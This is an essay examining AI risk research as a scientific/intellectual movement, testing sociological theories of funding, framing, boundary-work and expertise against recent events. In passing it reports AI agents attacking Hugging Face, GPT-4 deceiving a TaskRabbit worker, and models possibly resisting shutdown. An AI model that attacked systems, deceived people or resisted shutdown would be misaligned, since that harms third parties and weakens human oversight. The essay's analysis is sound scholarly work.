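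Parapsychology is one of the better-known fields that failed to gain scientific legitimacy. Its researchers have run controlled experiments on telepathy and similar powers since the 1930s. They adopted strict methods and kept their distance from stage psychics, and in 1969 the American Association for the Advancement of Science admitted their professional society as an affiliate. Most scientists still don't believe the field's findings, because the effects tend to shrink or vanish when sceptics repeat the experiments.

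## What does the scholarship predict for AI risk research, and how well has it done?

A few well-documented recoveries can't give the odds for AI risk research, but sociologists have drawn general claims from cases like these, and a new field is a chance to check them. In the most ambitious attempt to generalise, *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) asked which social conditions make a new research programme likely to emerge, win prestige and gain a stable place in institutions. They deliberately studied failed movements as well as successful ones, which helps counter the bias towards dramatic recoveries.

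A scientific/intellectual movement, in their sense, is a collective effort to pursue a research programme, and it counts as a movement only if other scholars resist it. It also has to organise, and it eventually either fails or becomes an ordinary part of scholarship. AI risk research fits this description, and it has not yet failed or become ordinary scholarship. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), a paper about social workers' part in AI, describes AI safety as an emerging research community and not yet a discipline, partly because people keep changing the name of the concern.

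The theory does not address whether a movement's ideas are true. In an interview for MIRI, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Frickel called the belief that the best new ideas drive science "largely mistaken". In his view, ideas win when their supporters build networks and alliances. His example was climate science, where researchers had good data but still lost ground in American politics to opponents who organised first. The theory could therefore describe the rise of a false alarm as well as a true one, so the theory's success or failure is not evidence about the danger of AI.

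### Status, money, meeting places and framing

Frickel and Gross propose that a movement is more likely to emerge when eminent scholars have complaints about the main direction of their field. Eminent scholars are freer to take risks because their careers can survive being wrong. We would therefore expect senior AI scientists to have been the first to raise concerns about AI catastrophe. Instead, Yudkowsky and Bostrom did most of the early work, and Stuart Russell, a senior AI scientist, began speaking about it only around 2013. Norbert Wiener was already eminent when he voiced his worries in 1960, but no movement followed.

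They also expect movements to do better when they have access to resources, meaning jobs and prestige as well as money. AI risk research has had plenty of money. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Manifund's figure for 2025 is $409 million, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of grant. Large gifts began while Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni were still dismissing the danger, so the money wasn't simply a reward for acceptance. University jobs were much scarcer, and the field made up for that with jobs at non-profits and companies.

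The theory's third condition is access to places where members can spend time with possible recruits. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a critical discussion of the theory, lists laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments among them. AI risk researchers had forums, student clubs and fellowships, which served the same purpose. The effect of these places on recruitment is harder to judge, because applications to the MATS fellowship rose steeply in the years when ChatGPT was getting wide attention. The fellowships may have given newly interested people somewhere to go without having created their interest.

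Finally, members have to frame their ideas to suit the people they want to persuade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was framed for machine learning researchers and met much less resistance than Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But a frame that appeals to one discipline can put off another. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which examines how experts in AI safety and ethics regard research on human beings, notes that machine learning researchers tend to favour technical, measurable goals over effects on society.

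The claim about framing also risks being circular. If the only evidence that a frame suits its audience is that the audience accepted it, nothing could disprove the claim. A proper test would be to ask AI researchers which of several descriptions of the same problem they find most congenial, then check which one they later cite.

*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* argues that Frickel and Gross generalise about the conditions that help movements but say little about how those conditions help, and that "general theory" is too grand a name for this. The criticism is fair, and it applies to AI risk research, which acquired money, meeting places and a suitable frame in the same few years. Its growth is consistent with all three claims but doesn't show which of these conditions mattered.

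### Nine predictions and their record

Scholars of boundary-work seldom make forecasts, and the older studies were not about AI, but their cases contain recurring patterns. The table below presents five of these as predictions, (a) to (e), each with a result that would count against it. The last column shows whether each prediction concerns past events, future events, or both.

| Source | Prediction | Evidence so far | Verdict | Past or future |
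|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frickel and Gross on status | Eminent AI scientists start the movement | A self-taught writer and a philosopher started it, and eminent AI scientists joined later | Not | Past |
| Frickel and Gross on resources | It grows when it has money, jobs and prestige | Large gifts came before most of the growth | Borne out | Both |
| Frickel and Gross on recruitment | It grows when members have places to meet recruits | Forums, clubs and fellowships supplied many researchers | Borne out | Both |
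| Frickel and Gross on framing | It gains acceptance when members suit their ideas to established scholars | *Concrete Problems* met less resistance than *Superintelligence* | Borne out | Past |
| Gieryn; Granqvist and Laurila | (a) Newly respectable researchers disown the founders. Fails if they keep crediting them and working with them | Anthropic's leaders keep their distance from effective altruism, while many researchers take its donors' money and credit its pioneers | Partly | Both |
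| Gieryn on phrenology; the cold fusion case | (b) Institutions accept a narrower concern under a new name. Fails if they adopt the whole claim | Officials prefer "security" and "frontier AI", but some leaders openly discuss losing control of AI | Partly | Both |
| Granqvist and Laurila | (c) Opponents attack the association most when the claims gain ground. Fails if attacks peak when nobody is listening | Attacks rose in autumn 2023 and September 2026, but also after FTX collapsed | Partly | Both |
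| Suchman; Gieryn | (d) Standing differs by audience and country. Fails if they all react alike | British and American governments have diverged, as have liberal and conservative voters | Borne out | Both |
| The ageing, asteroid and cold fusion cases | (e) Once others can reproduce the evidence, it matters more than reputation. Fails if opinion still follows people's associations | Outsiders can check only some of the evidence | Too early | Future |

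Prediction (b) has come true mainly in official language. Britain's AI Security Institute and California's SB 53 treat the problem as a set of specific hazards. Physicists similarly now study fusion in metals without endorsing a tabletop power source. But Andy Burnham's appeal in November went well beyond specific hazards, and AI company staff now say in public that AI could kill everyone. The narrow and full versions of the worry coexist, which didn't happen in the older cases.

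### When did the movement begin?

A defender of Frickel and Gross could save their claim about eminent scholars by treating the early rationalists as a discussion group and dating the movement from about 2013, when people began trying to win over AI scientists. Russell was involved by then, so the prediction would hold.

This reading is fairly reasonable, because a movement in their sense has to meet resistance from other scholars, and most scholars had never heard of LessWrong. But established AI scientists were already resisting the idea in 2009, when AAAI's panel dismissed the danger, four years before Russell spoke up.

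Under the theory, a movement can also emerge when people from a different background enter a field. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* gives the example of women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that its accepted wisdom ignored their experience. The rationalists resemble these scholars only loosely, because they mostly stayed outside AI departments. AI risk research is an exception, but the claim is only about what is "more likely", so one exception can't refute it.

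### Have the newcomers disowned the founders?

Nanotechnologists dropped Drexler, and psychedelic researchers present themselves as the opposite of Timothy Leary. The evidence from AI is much more mixed. Dario and Daniela Amodei have distanced themselves from effective altruism. But at an effective altruism conference in New York in October 2026, the genetics researcher Nadav Brandes told AFP that without the movement's "pioneers" nobody would take AI safety very seriously even today. According to the report, carried by eNCA, Brandes had at first found the cause "a little bit off-putting".

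Some effective altruists are now also distancing their movement from AI safety. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health had received much more of the movement's money for many years. Olvera, a member since 2017, says people are judging effective altruism by its "loudest minority". Gieryn's cases don't include a movement distancing itself from the most successful field to grow out of it.

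People who share the worry may also want new leaders. Williams argues that effective altruists are too open to handing the future over to AI, and that "humanists" should lead the opposition to it. This is closer to classic expulsion, because Williams supports the cause but wants other people to lead it.

Funding probably explains much of the difference from nanotechnology, since most independent safety researchers still depend on donors close to effective altruism. If so, researchers with other sources of income should be more willing to disown it. Anthropic, which has investors, fits this pattern. However, this explanation was formed after the fact and needs to be tested on new cases.

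### Do attacks follow success?

Opponents of AI regulation focused their attacks on effective altruism in September 2026, just after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay had reached a huge audience. On 15 September, Fox News published *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), which described Moskovitz as a Democratic megadonor. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that by 24 September the president's allies were trying to make Amodei the face of "doomerism". Wang (2026) was still alleging a "premeditated effort" at the end of October, in the Stanford Review article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*.

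In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting much of the criticism of AI safety, but concedes that many well-funded groups are spreading the warnings about AI risk and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. This resembles the contest between movement and counter-movement that Frickel described in climate politics.

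Two earlier episodes fit the prediction less well. A scandal or a business dispute can evidently provoke attacks as much as a successful argument can. Critics turned on effective altruism in November 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried had committed fraud, at a time when few politicians were listening to warnings about AI. Pete Hegseth attacked the movement in February 2026 over a military contract.

Raw counts of attacks can also mislead, because articles of every kind increase when a subject is in the news. Suppose critics publish 100 articles about AI safety in a quiet month, 10 of which attack its association with effective altruism, and 1,000 in a busy month, 100 of which do. Attacks on the association would have risen tenfold, but critics would be no more inclined to make them. The prediction should therefore be about the share of criticism that mentions the association, which nobody seems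 to have measured.

Not all the critics want to protect the industry. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) attacked the movement from the left for giving Silicon Valley's rich a justification for hoarding wealth. Frickel credits Gross with the idea that an intellectual movement can make a whole field look liberal or conservative. Conservatives can point to a 2024 survey, cited by Forlini, in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, but criticism from the left makes it harder to label the field liberal. In NPR's guide to the dispute, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue (2026) rejects the idea of two opposing sides and describes a range of competing factions.

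### Predictions made after the event

The table looks fairly good for the sociologists, with four predictions borne out and three partly so. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone choosing predictions now already knows what happened. Suppose that a person searching a record this large has a 70% chance of finding some support for any prediction, true or false. About six of nine predictions would then appear to succeed, wholly or partly, even if the theories behind them were worthless. (The 70% is invented, but the true figure is surely not small.)

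Some of the successes would be expected under any theory. Nobody would have expected a Chinese standards committee and a Fox News audience to think alike about AI, so the success of prediction (d) gives the scholarship little support. A riskier prediction would specify in advance which audiences will be more receptive, for example that governments with few leading AI companies will be friendlier to the warnings than governments with many. Britain and the United States fit that prediction, but it was based on them, so they can't be used to test it.

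The field is not an independent test of the theory either. Muehlhauser was running MIRI when he interviewed Frickel in 2014, and later, for the field's largest funder, he studied how young fields grow. Frickel compared the theory to "a recipe for building and sustaining expert collective action", though one still in development. If people in the field used the theory as a recipe, their success would show that it can work, but would be weaker evidence about movements whose members have never read it. There is no record of how far the interview affected anyone's plans.

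Better tests lie in the future, and people can fix the terms now:

- If prediction (a) is right, safety researchers who gain other sources of income by 2030 will distance themselves from effective altruism more than those who still rely on its donors.
- Prediction (b) implies that the next binding national law on advanced AI will name hazards such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and will not mention extinction.
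- For prediction (c), the share of criticism that mentions effective altruism should rise as such a law approaches a vote and fall if the law fails.
- Prediction (e) applies when unconnected laboratories reproduce a dangerous behaviour in a model that anyone can download. Sceptics should then accept the finding whoever made it first. If acceptance still depends on political party or on who paid for the work, the prediction is wrong.

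Even good results on all four would come from a single field. Frickel said that case studies can't produce general knowledge, and he wanted researchers to compare many movements across disciplines and decades.

### Where AI strains the theory

Frickel and Gross expect eminent scholars to lead a movement and resources to help it. In AI, some of the people issuing the warnings run the wealthiest AI companies. The movement helped fund one of these companies, OpenAI, which Scribner notes reportedly received a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. These leaders have more resources than any professor, but they also make money from the technology they warn about, and the theory's four propositions don't cover that conflict of interest.

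The conflict adds to the common suspicion that the warnings are marketing or a bid for favourable rules. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers with no ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites the newer AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. Alexander is a prominent rationalist, but his argument is a good answer to the claim that the companies invented the fear. It doesn't show that the companies are disinterested in the rules they propose, because someone can sincerely fear a disaster and still prefer a remedy that suits their business.

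Much of the best evidence is also private. A chemist who doubted Drexler could read all his calculations, but AI companies decide which outsiders may examine their strongest models and internal records. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Coefficient's chief executive expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the companies' own valuations. Resources therefore strengthen this movement, as the theory predicts, but also tie it to the fortunes of the firms it is supposed to check.

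Politicians have taken over much of the boundary-drawing. Gieryn wrote mainly about scientists, such as Tyndall and the Edinburgh anatomists, who wanted to persuade governments and the public. In September 2026, by contrast, the president of the United States declared a scientific concern a hoax. Frickel and Gross allow for outside political influence, but in their theory researchers seek the approval of other scholars. A researcher can now have that approval even as a government department classes the whole subject as an enemy ideology.

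### Who is an expert before the science is settled?

Boundary-work studies leave open who deserves to be called an expert, but governments making decisions about AI have to answer that question. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff, address this problem in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They start from the fact that governments have to make decisions before scientists agree. Once a dispute is over, anyone can see whose judgement was sound, but that is too late to help a minister.

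They propose judging people by relevant experience instead of certificates, and they distinguish several kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise know enough to add to the work. People with interactional expertise know enough to discuss the work intelligently with those who do it, as a good science journalist or sociologist might. People with referred expertise have contributed to a related field and so understand what good work there involves.

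Their main example is a group of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, where rain left radioactive fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. The farmers knew how sheep grazed and how water ran off the hills, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans say the farmers were experts without certificates. Their expertise did not come from having a stake in the farms. If London financiers had bought the farms the day before the accident, they would have gained the right to be heard as owners, but the farmers would still have been the ones with the knowledge.

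The same reasoning can exclude people. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask for carrying nuclear waste, in front of television cameras, and the flask survived. Experts pointed out that the organisers had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon, which could have dug into the ground and worsened the impact, and that no rails lay beyond the point of collision to pierce the flask. Viewers couldn't have known that these things mattered. Similarly, the story of GPT-4 deceiving a TaskRabbit worker looks different to someone who knows how much help the model had.

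Applied to AI, this approach raises the standing of some of the field's outsiders and lowers that of its famous supporters. A self-taught researcher who has run careful experiments on language models has contributory expertise about how those models behave. A Fields medallist who signs a statement about AI has no such expertise, and Collins and Evans count scientists outside their own specialism as ordinary citizens. Geoffrey Hinton has contributory expertise on neural networks, but at best referred expertise on whether people could control a superintelligence. The approach also gives little weight to polls of AI researchers in general, because most of them have never studied the question.

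Collins and Evans's account of expertise doesn't settle who is an expert on extinction, because nobody has any experience of it. They separate the question of which fields are relevant from the question of who is competent within them, and admit that they have "almost nothing to say" about the first. They can rule out astrologers, but the dispute over AI is largely about whether the relevant field is machine learning, safety engineering, forecasting or something else.

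Collins and Evans's classification of sciences is more helpful. Some disputes are unsettled now but should eventually end, such as whether a given model resists being shut down, provided outsiders can test it. Others concern a unique course of events too complicated to predict, and in some of these, such as global warming, people's reactions also change the outcome. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe seems to be a dispute of this last kind, since a successful warning would help prevent what it predicted. Collins and Evans expect no scientific agreement on such questions in the foreseeable future, so politics has a larger and more lasting part in the decision.

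Politicians still have no authority over the facts. Collins and Evans note that local politics influenced both sides of the argument about phrenology in Edinburgh, but it would have been absurd to ask the city's politicians about the structure of the brain. A president may decide that beating China is worth some risk, and voters can judge that decision. But when he calls the risk a hoax, he is making a claim about AI, and winning an election doesn't make him an expert on it.

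In a well-known reply, *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, objected that the public also needs to challenge the questions experts are asked, besides supplying missing expertise and choosing once the experts have reported. Her reason was that a precise answer to the wrong question is no use. AI ethics researchers make a similar complaint when a company tests whether a model can help with biological weapons but never asks whom its ordinary use will harm.
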